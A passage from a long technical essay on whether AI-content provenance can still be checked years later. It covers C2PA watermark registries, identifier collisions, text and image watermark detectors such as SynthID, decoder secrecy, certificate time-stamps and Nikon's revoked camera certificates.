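That exception would help the historian if the flood picture came from Adobe's generator, Firefly, whose website attaches credentials automatically, but it wouldn't help her with a real photograph. If the photographer had deleted the credential, her search would return nothing, as it would for a photograph that never had one. A Crossref member that withdraws an article has to leave a notice in its place, but Adobe doesn't mention any equivalent. I think most users would agree that a registry of private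 people's photographs has to allow deletion, but it could keep just the identifier and the removal date without exposing the picture.

### C2PA's list of algorithms

Software can look beyond Adobe's registry by starting from C2PA's algorithm list. Each entry has a name, the type of mark, the media it works on and a contact address, and may include a resolver's address. C2PA's copy of 4 November 2026 has 57 entries, 48 for watermarks and nine for fingerprints. Thirty-two date from 2026. Only nine entries, belonging to six operators, include a resolver.

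| Operator | Entries with a resolver | Media | What the software looks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trufo | 2 | Images, audio, video | A 44- or 88-bit watermark, or a fingerprint |
| AIWatermark | 3 | Images, audio, video (one entry each) | A watermark, 256 bits long for images |
| DeepMark | 1 | Audio | A watermark of 128 bits per second |
| BlockFact | 1 | Images, audio, video | A 32-bit watermark |
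| Monolith | 1 | All media, including text | A SHA-256 hash |
| AIDR | 1 | Audio | A 40-bit watermark |

Some of these would not help the historian. DeepMark describes its service as a demo that signs manifests with test certificates, so no trust list would accept the signatures. Monolith's "fingerprint" is an ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a shrunken copy won't match. AIDR marks only speech. That leaves Trufo, AIWatermark and BlockFact, whose listed resolvers might recognise a picture from a social network.

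There are more resolvers than the list shows, because an operator can run one without listing it. None of Adobe's seven entries gives a resolver address, although Adobe publishes it in its developer guide. The descriptions of LumaTrace, ImmoStory and QuatMark also mention a lookup service or a way to recover the manifest, but their entries give no address. A browser that relies only on the list can't find these services, though a person can by reading documentation.

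The share of entries with a resolver may well rise. An older copy that C2PA published has 28 entries, the latest from 26 February 2026, and none includes a resolver, so all nine addresses appeared within about eight months.

The list doesn't cover every watermark in use. Google and OpenAI have no entries. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms* says the C2PA specification requires a listed algorithm, but version 2.3 says only that the algorithm "should" be on the list, so a company can mark its pictures with an unlisted watermark and still follow the standard. The list also doesn't supply decoders. For a proprietary watermark, the historian would learn the vendor's name and a contact address, and would then depend on the vendor to respond.

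### Getting onto the list and staying on it

According to C2PA's *Soft Binding Algorithm List*, anyone who submits a new entry must work for the company that owns the algorithm or maintain the open-source version. The algorithm must be able to embed or extract an identifier for recovering manifests, and any web addresses in the entry must work. C2PA's technical working group approves entries and can later remove any that are malicious or don't conform.

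The rules require addresses to work as a condition of approval, but they don't require an operator to keep its resolver running afterwards, warn anyone before closing it or name a successor. They don't provide for regular checks either. Crossref's members, by contrast, have to keep their addresses current even after they leave Crossref.

C2PA could perhaps treat an entry with a dead address as non-conformant and remove it. Removal would tidy the list for people building new software, but it would hurt anyone with an old picture, since the entry might be the only public record of who made the watermark. It would be more useful to keep the entry and mark it as retired, with the retirement date and the location of any surviving copy of the records.

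C2PA already handles changes to its file format this way. When it deprecates part of the format, new software must stop writing that part, but validators should continue to read it. The algorithm list has no deprecated status, and at least one company's entries have changed with no record of the change in the list. In the older copy, entries 8 and 9 were two Trufo image watermarks called ai.trufo.gen1.image and ai.trufo.gen1.image-lite. In the November copy, the same two numbers, with the same entry dates in August 2024, belong to a different Trufo watermark and a fingerprint. The old names no longer appear, so if a manifest from 2025 uses one of them, software that checks the current list won't find a matching entry.

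The replacement may have done no harm, since Trufo may never have used the old watermarks on public pictures. C2PA also keeps the list in a code repository, which normally preserves earlier versions, so someone willing to search could find the old entries. But the replacement happened within about two years, and persistent identifier systems have good reason to avoid such changes.

The rule about who may submit changes could also cause trouble after a company closes. Suppose BlockFact closed and a library had a full copy of its registry. The library would neither own the algorithm nor employ anyone from the company, so under a literal reading of the rule it couldn't correct the resolver's address. C2PA's working group would presumably make an exception if asked, but writing the exception into the rules while the companies still exist would be safer.

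### When two pictures get the same number

Even a registry that stays open can return the wrong record if two pictures carry the same number. The risk depends on the number's length and how the operator chooses it.

Suppose an operator picks a random 32-bit number for each picture. There are 2^32 such numbers, or about 4.3 billion. Any two pictures can clash by getting the same number, so the number of possible clashes grows with the square of the number of pictures. Among n pictures there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^32 chance of clashing. The expected number of clashes is therefore about n²/2^33, which reaches one at about 93,000 pictures, where the chance of at least one clash is about 63%. With a million pictures, the operator should expect around 116 clashing pairs.

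If the operator counts upwards instead, no number repeats until all 4.3 billion have been used. BlockFact, a service on C2PA's list, derives its 32-bit number from a hash. Hashes behave like random numbers, so the figure of 93,000 applies unless BlockFact checks each new number against those already used. AIDR, which is also on the list, has 32 bits for each clip too, but its own register issues the numbers and can prevent repeats.

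Longer numbers make the problem go away without a central counter.

| Random bits | Items at which one clash is expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 93,000 | BlockFact |
| 44 | 5.9 million | Trufo's shorter watermark |
| 68 | 24 billion | The TrustMark number in Adobe's guide |
| 88 | 25 trillion | Trufo's longer watermark |
| 192 | About 10^29 | The part of ImmoStory's watermark that identifies a video |

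These figures are based on the assumption that every bit is random and available for the identifier, which the companies don't always make clear in their descriptions. Even random 68-bit identifiers would give about 17 pairs of matching identifiers among Google's 100 billion items, while numbering the items in sequence would take only 37 bits.

Counting has its own drawbacks. Every part of the company that marks pictures has to draw from the same counter or from a block of numbers reserved for it. A successor has to know where the counter stopped, or it will reissue old numbers. When numbers run in order, a forger who knows one valid number can easily guess others.

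A clash needn't mislead anyone if the operator has planned for it. The API lets a resolver return several manifests, and the browser can compare fingerprints to pick the right one. Without fingerprints, the historian might receive a valid, signed manifest for someone else's picture.

### Whose number is it?

Two registries can also issue the same number. If both count from one, each will have a picture number 12,345, and someone who reads that number in a file needs to know which registry issued it. DOIs solve this with a prefix and ARKs with an institution's number. Librarians and programmers call a set of names under one authority a namespace.

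In C2PA's system, the algorithm's name is mainly what identifies whose watermark it is. The name normally starts with the company's domain name in reverse, as in com.adobe.trustmark.P, and the browser sends it along with the number. This works when only one company uses the watermark, but it fails when several companies use the same open-source watermark, because the decoder reads all their marks and can't distinguish them.

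AIWatermark, Reconize and ImmoStory already mark videos with the same model, VideoSeal, from Meta's AI researchers. If they use the same version, a program that finds 256 bits in a video can't determine which of the three to query. The same problem can arise with TrustMark, Adobe's free software. A newspaper could use it to mark its photos and keep the manifests in its own registry, so a browser that detected a TrustMark number and queried Adobe would get no match.

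Some companies put a namespace inside the watermark. ImmoStory uses 64 of its 256 bits for a constant that is the same in all its videos. AIDR, which uses an unmodified open watermark from Sony, reserves eight of its 40 bits for a brand code. Eight bits allow only 256 codes, so one in 256 random numbers from other users of the same watermark would contain AIDR's code. With 64 bits, an accidental match is practically impossible. But no organisation assigns these codes, and nothing prevents a second company from choosing AIDR's. C2PA would be the obvious body to keep a register of them.

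Adobe and Digimarc, a watermarking company, have tried another solution, described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*. Each picture carries two watermarks. One holds the identifier, and the other, written with TrustMark, shows which company's technology made the first. A browser extension reads the second watermark with open-source code, loads the matching decoder and requests the manifest from that company. The two companies tested this in both of their extensions.

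The signpost removes the guesswork from the second and third steps of the lookup, and even after a closure the historian would at least learn whose watermark she had. But somebody has to preserve the table that connects each signpost to a company, and the second decoder may be proprietary. C2PA's API document describes a related service that records which registry or registries hold the manifest for each watermark. It could send people to a second copy if the first disappeared, but somebody would have to run this lookup service too.

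### A fingerprint standard without an issuer

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), the fingerprint-based code mentioned earlier for handling resized images, avoids all these numbering problems. It became ISO 24138 in 2024. Like a Software Heritage identifier, an ISCC has no issuer, and anyone with the file can compute it.

The full code has several parts. For one part of an image's code, the software reduces the picture to a tiny greyscale version and records its broad pattern of light and dark as a string of bits. It compares two copies by counting the bits that differ. Another part is an ordinary hash of the file. The historian could compute both parts in 2036 without an account, a key or a trained model.

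Many other fingerprints are harder to preserve. Adobe's depends on a neural network, so a future user would need the trained network as well as a description of the method. WritersLogic, a company with several text fingerprints on C2PA's list, says that one of its fingerprints uses no model, so any verifier can reproduce it.

But an ISCC on its own doesn't show where the picture came from, because it contains no signature, date or generator name. To get those, the historian needs a database that links the code to a manifest. The database also has to support searches for near matches, since her copy's code may differ by a few bits. The ISCC entry, third on C2PA's list, has no resolver.

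ISCC does make a registry easier to replace. With an identifier watermark, a new operator needs the old operator's table of numbers, because there is no way to work out from a picture which number belongs to which manifest. Anyone who has the pictures and their manifests can recompute the ISCC codes and open a new registry without permission. Small thumbnails like the ones Adobe stores would probably be enough for the visual part of the code, since the procedure shrinks every picture anyway. A new operator would still have to obtain the thumbnails and manifests, and at present only Adobe can provide the ones in its cloud.

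## Detecting a watermark that only its maker can read

A presence-only watermark doesn't depend on a registry like Adobe's. Constantin reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (2026) that Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. Google can recognise the mark without a record of any of these files.

The detector needs the right version of the decoder, a secret of some kind, and a threshold for how strong a pattern must be to count as a watermark. All of this would probably fit on a memory stick, but often only one company has it.

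### A worked example in text

The role of the secret is easiest to see in a simple textbook scheme for text from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023), which works differently from SynthID. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into two lists, which are equal in size in this example. It then slightly raises the odds of every token on the favoured list. The split changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd.

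To check a text, a detector with the same key repeats the splits and counts how many tokens were on the favoured list. According to *WaterJudge* (2024), the detector can run without the language model. It needs only the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the hashing function that makes the splits.

Take a passage of 200 tokens. If nobody marked it, each token has an even chance of being on the favoured list, so the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. Suppose the detector counts 130. The z-score gives the distance from chance in standard deviations:

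z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a detector that reports a mark when z is above 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. This detector would report a mark in the passage, which has 130 favoured tokens out of 200, but not if the passage had only 128. A passage half as long with the same share of favoured tokens, 65 out of 100, has a z of only 3, so the detector would not report a mark.

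If the company closes and nobody keeps the key, a historian may still have the text, the tokenizer and the published method. She can make up a key, but it will produce splits unrelated to the model's choices, so each token again has an even chance of being counted. The expected count returns to 100 and the expected z to 0, the same as for unmarked text, so she can't detect the watermark even though it is still intact in the text.

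Trying every key wouldn't help her. With a 64-bit key, there would be about 18 billion billion keys to try, and hundreds of trillions of wrong ones would also score above 4 on this passage by chance.

The operator has to choose a threshold and document it. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts, so an operator should test its threshold on plenty of ordinary text. Editing makes the choice harder, because replacing one token also changes the split for the next. If an editor replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random, only about 56% (0.75 × 0.75) are still original tokens that follow an original token, and z falls from 4.2 to about 2.4. A detector with a threshold of 4 would then miss the passage, while a threshold of 2.33 would just catch it but would also wrongly flag about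 1% of unmarked texts.

OpenAI's commercial text detector shows a similar drop. When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, it catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

### How SynthID differs

SynthID's text version chooses each token through a kind of knockout tournament instead of using a favoured list. The software scores the candidate tokens with several pseudorandom functions, compares them in successive rounds, and adds the winner to the text (Rijo, *Explaining SynthID*, 2026). Anthropic uses a version of this method for its Claude models. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can check a list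 of moves against it.

The check works only if the text contains enough words that could easily have been different. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph that has about eight such words. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, compared with four in the unmarked version. If each word has an even chance of matching, seven or more would match by luck about 3.5% of the time, which is too often for a confident verdict.

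Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, released its code for the text method in October 2024, so anyone can keep a copy. But the code can't detect the watermark without the key, and Anthropic notes that another company's AI would have a different key even if it used the same kind of watermark. Someone therefore has to preserve the key, which is very small. Even in a variant that *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes, where the favoured list never changes and is itself the key, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need only about 12 kilobytes. However, someone outside the company can preserve the key only if the company has given them a copy, for instance through escrow.

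For the image version, Google trained two neural networks together, an encoder that adds faint changes to a finished picture and a decoder that turns any picture into a score. The pattern exists only in the networks' learned weights, so detecting it later requires keeping the trained decoder, which no short key can replace.

Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by comparison with real pictures, because simple statistical formulas had proved unreliable. They run the decoder on n pictures known to be unmarked and count how many score at least as high as the picture being tested. Adding one to this count and dividing by n + 1 gives a p-value. To flag no more than 0.1% of unmarked pictures, a detector needs at least 999 of them for comparison. A second set, of marked pictures, lets the system decline to answer in doubtful cases. Someone reviving the decoder in 2036 could easily find unmarked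 pictures, but would have to search for ones that certainly had the mark.

SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, which helps the system last. Google can use the same mark for every image model it runs, now and later. Unlike with Tree-Ring, nobody has to preserve the models to read the mark.

| Watermark | What the detector needs | Who could run it after a closure |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook text scheme | Tokenizer, hashing function, key, threshold | Anyone who has the key |
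| Claude's version of SynthID's text mark | Tokenizer, detection code, Anthropic's key, threshold | Anyone to whom Anthropic had given the key |
| SynthID for images | Google's trained decoder, threshold, comparison pictures | Any partner that has a copy of the decoder |
| TrustMark, VideoSeal | A published decoder, threshold | Anyone who has saved a copy |

### What Google's portal offers

Google tested an early version of its SynthID Detector portal with journalists and researchers from May 2025 and opened the portal to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The portal checks uploaded images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to come. Rijo's explainer reports that Google also named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as an adopter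 in May 2026, but the portal's front page doesn't list it, so a company can evidently adopt the watermark before the public can check its files.

Google's count of marked images and videos rose from just over 100 billion on 19 May 2026 to more than 180 billion at the October opening, an increase of roughly 570 million a day. Over the same period, the total length of marked audio rose from 60,000 years to 240,000. Constantin reports that Google's checking tools in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle only a little over a million requests a day.

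The portal requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative confirmed to Simons that there is no other way to use it. According to Rijo, the portal also has daily limits, accepts 20 file formats, keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, and bans automated bulk checking. A library might want to run its archive of 2026 news pictures through the detector now and store the results in case the detector isn't available later, but the ban means its staff would have to upload the pictures by hand.

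Stored results would also be hard to interpret. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the portal's documents, and according to the portal's FAQ, the detector in very rare cases reports a mark on a file that never had one. Google can improve the decoder or change the threshold at any time, so an archive that keeps a result should at least record the date of the check.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* that Google said the tool was available globally in English from the day of its statement. In that statement, Google did not say how long the portal would run. The nearest thing to a commitment is a remark by Gowal and colleagues that once marked content is in circulation, "we have to be able to detect it." The remark suggests that SynthID's builders took the problem seriously, but they were explaining a design choice, and nobody outside Google can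 hold the company to it.

### When several companies rely on one detector

Sharing a watermark saves people from trying detectors one by one. It also protects the smaller partners' content, because Google could still read Kakao's watermarks if Kakao closed its image generator or shut down entirely. Srinivasan's worry about what happens to a detector when its developer dissolves therefore applies less to Kakao than to a company with its own watermark.

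Suppose again, for illustration, that any operator has a 5% chance of closing its detector each year. If four companies run separate detectors and the closures are independent, there is about a 13% chance that all four are still running after ten years and about a 3% chance that none are. A single shared detector has about a 60% chance of still running and a 40% chance of having closed, so sharing makes it much more likely that every company's pictures become uncheckable at once. Any one picture has the same 60% chance of still being checkable either way. Sharing improves that chance only if the shared operator is more stable than the one it replaces, which is probably true when Google replaces a small company.

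That loss would be worse for partners that don't have their own decoders. Gowal and colleagues describe an arrangement in which another company uses both the encoder and the decoder as a service. If that service ended, the partner could not mark new files or read old ones. Simons reports that OpenAI's verification page reads SynthID marks only on files from OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI may have a copy of the decoder, or its page may send each request to Google. If Google stopped supporting the service, the page would be certain to keep working only if OpenAI had its own copy.

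A partner could also leave. If OpenAI moved its images to another watermark, it is unclear whether Google would keep checking for the marks OpenAI had already added. According to Gowal and colleagues, a watermark used by several companies has to contain a code that distinguishes them, so Google would need to keep the decoder and someone would need to maintain the short table that connects codes to companies. Google's agreements with its partners may settle this, as Crossref's contract does for publishers that leave, but Google's agreements are private.

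Text has no shared detector. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI has its own system, textGrain. Researchers get access to OpenAI's detector first, according to the company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Anthropic offers detection in a private preview for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Members of the public can't check an essay for either mark unless someone with access does it for them.

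*WaterJudge* suggests that models with the same tokenizer could share a watermarking convention, so that a single detector would work for all of them. A European Commission study of text marking (2026) includes the feasibility of unified detection among its five criteria, alongside effectiveness, robustness, reliability and accessibility. It defines robustness as a technique's maturity and its resilience to editing. None of the five definitions covers how long anyone will keep the detector running.

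A company that runs a separate detector for its own marks won't necessarily detect them well. Constantin reports that in July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's checker for images from its Muse Image models missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

### New versions and old pictures

Even if Google never closes the portal, it will want to improve the watermark. It can quickly replace the decoder on its own servers, but updating the encoder is harder because the old encoder's marks are already in billions of files that Google can't recall. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat the encoder as determining the version. They expect several versions to be in use eventually, and they list more computing, more complicated decisions, and weaknesses that one version may inherit from another as drawbacks.

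The decisions are complicated partly because false alarms add up across decoders. Suppose there are five generations of the watermark by 2036, each with its own decoder, and each decoder wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures. If their errors are independent, an unmarked picture checked by all five has about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. A million unmarked pictures would then produce about 5,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 from a single decoder. The operator can bring the total back to 0.1% by cutting each decoder's false-alarm rate to 0.02%, but the decoders will then miss more faint marks, which are most likely in old pictures that people have copied many times.

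One decoder may be able to learn several generations of the mark, which would avoid some of this. Someone would still have to train it on the old marks and test it on them each time the decoder changed.

Text watermarks have the same problem with keys. If a company changes its key every year, a detector in 2036 has to try ten keys on every document, which makes a false match about ten times as likely. The company also has to keep the tokenizers of its retired models, because a new tokenizer may split the same sentence into different tokens.

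The documentation needs to last as well. Anthropic publishes a table of which Claude models add a text watermark. Six of the older models may not add it reliably when a developer changes certain sampling settings. Someone who tests a 2026 text in 2036 and finds no mark will need that table to judge how reliable the result is.

Dropping an old generation saves money and reduces false alarms, and few visitors would notice. Leaving aside any duty under EU rules, suppose Google retired its 2026 image decoder in 2032 but kept the portal open. The historian uploads the flood picture with its watermark intact, and the page reports that it detected no watermark. This is worse for her than a closed website, because she would notice the closure. A portal could prevent the mistake by listing the generations it tests for and the years each was in use.

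### Secret and published decoders

Adobe, Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, have published the trained networks for some of their image watermarks, including Adobe's TrustMark, Meta's VideoSeal and Watermark Anything (WAM), and Microsoft's InvisMark. A library can save these networks and use them to test pictures in 2036 without an account or anyone's permission.

Publication also lets outsiders test the maker's claims. Gowal and colleagues downloaded all of these watermarks and compared them with SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They applied 30 kinds of alteration at their harshest settings to 10,000 photographs, with each detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. SynthID-O's detector found 99.7% of the marks, WAM's 83%, VideoSeal's 77% and TrustMark's 69%. Adobe and Meta can't easily test SynthID in the same way, because Google hasn't published its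 networks.

Outsiders have a few ways to examine a secret watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes statistical tests that sample a commercial language model's word choices in many contexts to check whether it is marking its text. Such a test can help a regulator check that a company is doing what it promised. It is little use to a historian because it requires a model that is still running, and it tests the model rather than a particular document. A model's ordinary word preferences can also produce a false positive.

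The argument for secrecy is that it hinders people who want to pass an AI-generated picture off as real, or to get a genuine photograph dismissed as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues say that public access to the encoder or decoder helps attackers and makes the mark particularly easy to remove. They consider forgery easier to limit than removal, by using secret codes inside the mark. They add that publishing one version may expose related versions that the company has kept private. The portal's ban on bulk checking makes more sense given these risks, since it hinders attackers as well as archives.

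Secrecy also makes a detected watermark stronger evidence of its source. Only Google and its partners are supposed to have SynthID's encoder, so a SynthID mark suggests that one of them added it. A TrustMark pattern shows only that somebody used Adobe's free software. A company could avoid this problem by publishing its decoder and keeping the encoder private, though the decoder would still help attackers.

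Supporters of publication can reply that a secret detector protects the public only while its owner chooses to run it, and that secrets leak. If Google's decoder leaked, attackers would have it, but archives wouldn't because they respect licences. Supporters can also point out that SynthID's accuracy figures come from Google's own tests. These are good arguments, but publication would still make misleading pictures easier to make during the weeks when most people see them.

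The case for publishing a decoder probably grows stronger as pictures age. Few people in 2036 will have a motive to strip the mark from an ordinary picture made ten years earlier, while historians will need the decoder more. A company could therefore keep each decoder secret while that generation of watermark is in use and publish it some years later. Forgery would then become easier, but a copy that a library had securely stored and dated before publication would still be good evidence, since a forger couldn't have used the published decoder to make it. The main obstacle is the inherited weaknesses that Gowal and colleagues mention. If the 2036 watermark is closely related to the 2026 one, publishing the old decoder could help people attack the new mark, and Google would have a legitimate reason to keep both secret.

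## Checking a signed credential after its certificate expires

Checking a signed manifest doesn't require a secret decoder, because the file contains the public key. But the key comes in a certificate that expires, and the certificates companies used in 2026 will almost certainly have expired by 2036.

Suppose the historian finds a second copy of the flood picture in a newspaper's archive. This copy is unchanged since the generator produced it and still has its manifest, so she doesn't need a registry. The generator's maker signed the manifest on 10 June 2026 with a certificate valid from 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2027. She checks the manifest on 10 June 2036.

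### The checks in order

A validator is software that checks manifests. C2PA doesn't fix the order of every check, but it is easiest to start with the file and work outwards.

1. The validator checks that the file, leaving out the manifest itself, still matches the manifest's hash.
2. It checks the signature.
3. It follows the certificate chain. The issuer of the signer's certificate signed it with a key of its own, which has a certificate too, and so on up to a root certificate.
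4. It looks for the root certificate on its trust list.
5. It looks for a time-stamp, which determines the date to compare with the certificates' validity periods.
6. It tries to find out whether the issuer had revoked the signer's certificate, which means cancelling it early, for example because somebody stole the key.

Checking the hash and the signature will give the same results in 2036 as in 2026. Most of the certificate chain is also in the file, because signers must include every certificate except the root. The root has to come from the trust list, since a forger could put his own root in the file.

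Each entry on the list should have a start date, and an end date if C2PA no longer trusts the issuer. If C2PA stops trusting an issuer in 2030 and adds an end date, a signature time-stamped in 2026 still passes, but if C2PA deletes the entry instead, the signature fails.

### What a time-stamp proves

By 2036 the generator's maker has been closed for five years, and anyone could have its private key. Whoever has it can sign a new picture and write "2026" in the manifest. C2PA lets signers record a claimed time of signing, but validators don't use it to decide whether the certificate was valid. Without independent evidence of the signing date, the validator checks the certificate against the current date and rejects the manifest because the certificate has expired.

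A time-stamp provides that evidence. Just after signing, the generator sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamp issuer. The issuer adds the current time, signs the result and returns it, and the generator puts this time-stamp in the manifest. The issuer never receives the picture. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, compares the issuer to an independent witness whose signature proves that the data existed by the stated time.

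The historian's validator checks the time-stamp issuer's signature, confirms that the time-stamp belongs to this manifest, and traces the issuer's certificate to a second trust list, which covers only time-stamp issuers. The table shows what happens if the other checks succeed. In the last two rows, the library's time-stamp issuer is on that list.

| Time-stamp in the manifest | Date the validator uses | Result in June 2036 |
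|---|---|---|
| None | 10 June 2036 | Rejected, because the certificate expired in 2027 |
| 10 June 2026, from an issuer on the list | 10 June 2026 | Accepted |
| 10 June 2026, from an issuer no longer on the list | 10 June 2036 | Rejected, as if there were no time-stamp |
| Added by a library on 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2027 | Accepted |
| Added by a library on 15 January 2030 | 15 January 2030 | Rejected, because the certificate had already expired |

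The time-stamp issuer's certificate will probably have expired by 2036 as well. C2PA still accepts the time-stamp if its date falls within that certificate's validity period, an exception it makes only for time-stamp issuers. This relies heavily on issuers to protect their old keys, because someone who obtained one could create new time-stamps dated 2026. C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a time-stamp issuer's certificate has been revoked.

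*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a formal analysis of the C2PA specifications, found that an attacker can replace a manifest's time-stamp without detection. An honest time-stamp issuer certifies only the current time, so a replacement could presumably make the flood picture look newer than it is, but not older.

Buchanan made a picture look older without attacking the issuer. C2PA allows a manifest to exclude parts of a file from the hash, and he used this to publish an image of winning lottery numbers with a time-stamp from hours before the draw. The image passed on Verify, a public website for checking Content Credentials. The time-stamp was genuine, but it covered only the hashed parts of the file. Validators must issue a notice when a manifest excludes anything besides itself and padding, and the historian should take that notice seriously.

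Some manifests have no time-stamp because the camera was offline when it signed them. C2PA's implementation guidance describes how other software can add a time-stamp later. In May, Canon launched a service that issues certificates and applies trusted time-stamps for two of its camera models. The service is for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Google's Pixel 10 phone keeps its own trusted time instead. Buchanan was highly sceptical of this design but had not tested it.

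### Revocation evidence inside the manifest

A validator can query the issuer's online service to find out whether a certificate was revoked. That lookup service, too, may have closed by 2036, and issuers have little reason to keep answering queries about certificates that expired nine years earlier.

C2PA therefore recommends that the signing software query the service just before signing and store the issuer's signed answer in the manifest. In 2036 the validator can use the stored answer to confirm, without going online, that the certificate was good when the maker signed the picture. This also protects the historian's privacy, since a live query can reveal which file she is checking. The stored answer counts only if the manifest also has a valid time-stamp.

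A "good" answer from after the signing date also counts, so an archive can obtain one later if the signer didn't. But storing an answer is only recommended, as is much of the rest of the revocation check. If no answer is stored, the validator may skip the live query. If it skips the query or gets no reply, it records a notice and doesn't reject the manifest.

The rules for live queries don't seem to work for old files. An answer counts only if the time-stamp falls within the period the answer covers, and an answer from 2036 won't cover 2026. Read literally, the rules then require the validator to treat the certificate as revoked, even if the issuer answered "good". C2PA is unlikely to have intended this, and software may not follow it, but it is another reason to rely on stored evidence.

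### What "indefinitely" assumes

According to the C2PA specification, signatures with trusted time-stamps "can undergo the validation process indefinitely". It also gives the example of a photograph whose manifest "would remain valid indefinitely", without mentioning that this too requires a time-stamp. The first claim is more careful and is defensible, since software can run validation at any date. But whether an old manifest passes depends on several things that C2PA can't guarantee.

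Checking a signed credential after its certificate expires depends partly on somebody keeping the old trust lists. C2PA publishes its list in a public code repository, so earlier versions should be available for as long as the repository is. C2PA also recommends that validators let users add their own trusted roots, so a historian could load a saved list from 2026. She should get it from a library or another source she trusts, because a forger could add a root to a copy.

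Validators must also still recognise the time-stamp issuer. The specification provides start and end dates for certificate issuers but not for time-stamp issuers. If C2PA removed a time-stamp issuer from its list, validators using the new list would ignore every time-stamp from that issuer, including genuine ones from years before. Every file that relied on those time-stamps would fail validation once its signing certificate expired. The historian could add the issuer back by hand if she knew that the removal was the problem.

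The algorithms must also remain safe. C2PA can retire an algorithm by deprecating it, as it does with old parts of the format, in which case validators must still accept it in old files. It can also remove the algorithm, and then validators must not support it. Version 2.3, from December 2025, has no deprecated hash or signature algorithms, so C2PA hasn't had to choose between the two for any algorithm on its current lists.

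All the signature algorithms that version 2.3 allows use RSA or elliptic curves, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. If that happened, C2PA would have good reason to stop allowing them, but every manifest signed with them would then fail validation, even with a time-stamp. A better rule would accept an old signature if a time-stamp made with a newer algorithm proved that the signature existed before the break. The validation steps in version 2.3 don't include such a rule.

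Finally, checking an old credential requires software that can read its format. A validator has to support only one version of the specification, and it may ignore anything in a manifest that it doesn't recognise. A product could therefore conform to the standard in 2036 without fully reading a manifest from 2026. The format has already changed. C2PA's implementation guidance describes adding a late time-stamp through a "time-stamp manifest", but C2PA replaced that method in May 2025. Reading old formats is probably the easiest of these problems to solve, since the standard is open and a library can save a working validator along with its files.

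### The frozen trust list

C2PA has already changed its main trust list once. It defined an official list in January 2024, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that the list was internal and unofficial until recently. This interim list determined which signers Verify treated as known. C2PA closed it to new certificates on 1 January 2026 and moved to a list with stricter rules. Certificate issuers on the new list must follow a published policy, and products must pass an evaluation before they can get certificates from those issuers.

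Many older files have signatures that trace back only to the interim list. C2PA promises that a file signed while its certificate was valid "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". But C2PA's *FAQs* say validators can choose whether to respect the interim list, so the promise doesn't guarantee that any validator will keep using the legacy model. Two validators that both follow C2PA's rules could check the same 2024 photograph on the same day and disagree about whether to trust its signer.

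Verify has been slow to move to the official lists. According to an early 2026 version of the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, it was still using the interim list and would switch "at some point". Until then, a file from a newly approved product would appear to come from an unknown signer if its certificate issuer was only on the official list. In October 2026 the FAQs still named Verify as a tool that uses the interim list. According to the FAQs, such tools might flag files signed under that list as relying on older roots.

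The promise about old files also depends on proof of when they were signed. C2PA added time-stamp issuers to its trust lists as part of the new programme, so some older time-stamps may come from issuers that never joined. If a validator recognises only the new list, it will ignore those time-stamps and reject the files once their signing certificates expire.

I think C2PA was right to introduce stricter rules and to freeze the interim list rather than delete it. But the list was a temporary measure for early products. Within about two years of defining its official list, C2PA was describing files signed under the interim list as legacy. An archive planning for 2036 should expect more changes like this.

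### Nikon's revoked certificates

A signature can also become untrustworthy before its certificate expires. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced Z6III camera firmware that supported a new Authenticity Service, which let photographers load a certificate and sign their pictures. The photographer Adam Horshack soon discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign a picture it hadn't taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

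Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate all the certificates issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the email. Like Horshack, photographers who had taken genuine pictures lost their proof.

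In principle, an issuer can revoke only some of a certificate's signatures, depending on their time-stamps, as C2PA points out. This works well if a thief steals a key on a known date, because everything signed earlier can remain valid. But Nikon's camera had the flaw from the day the service started, so no cutoff date could separate the genuine signatures from the false ones.

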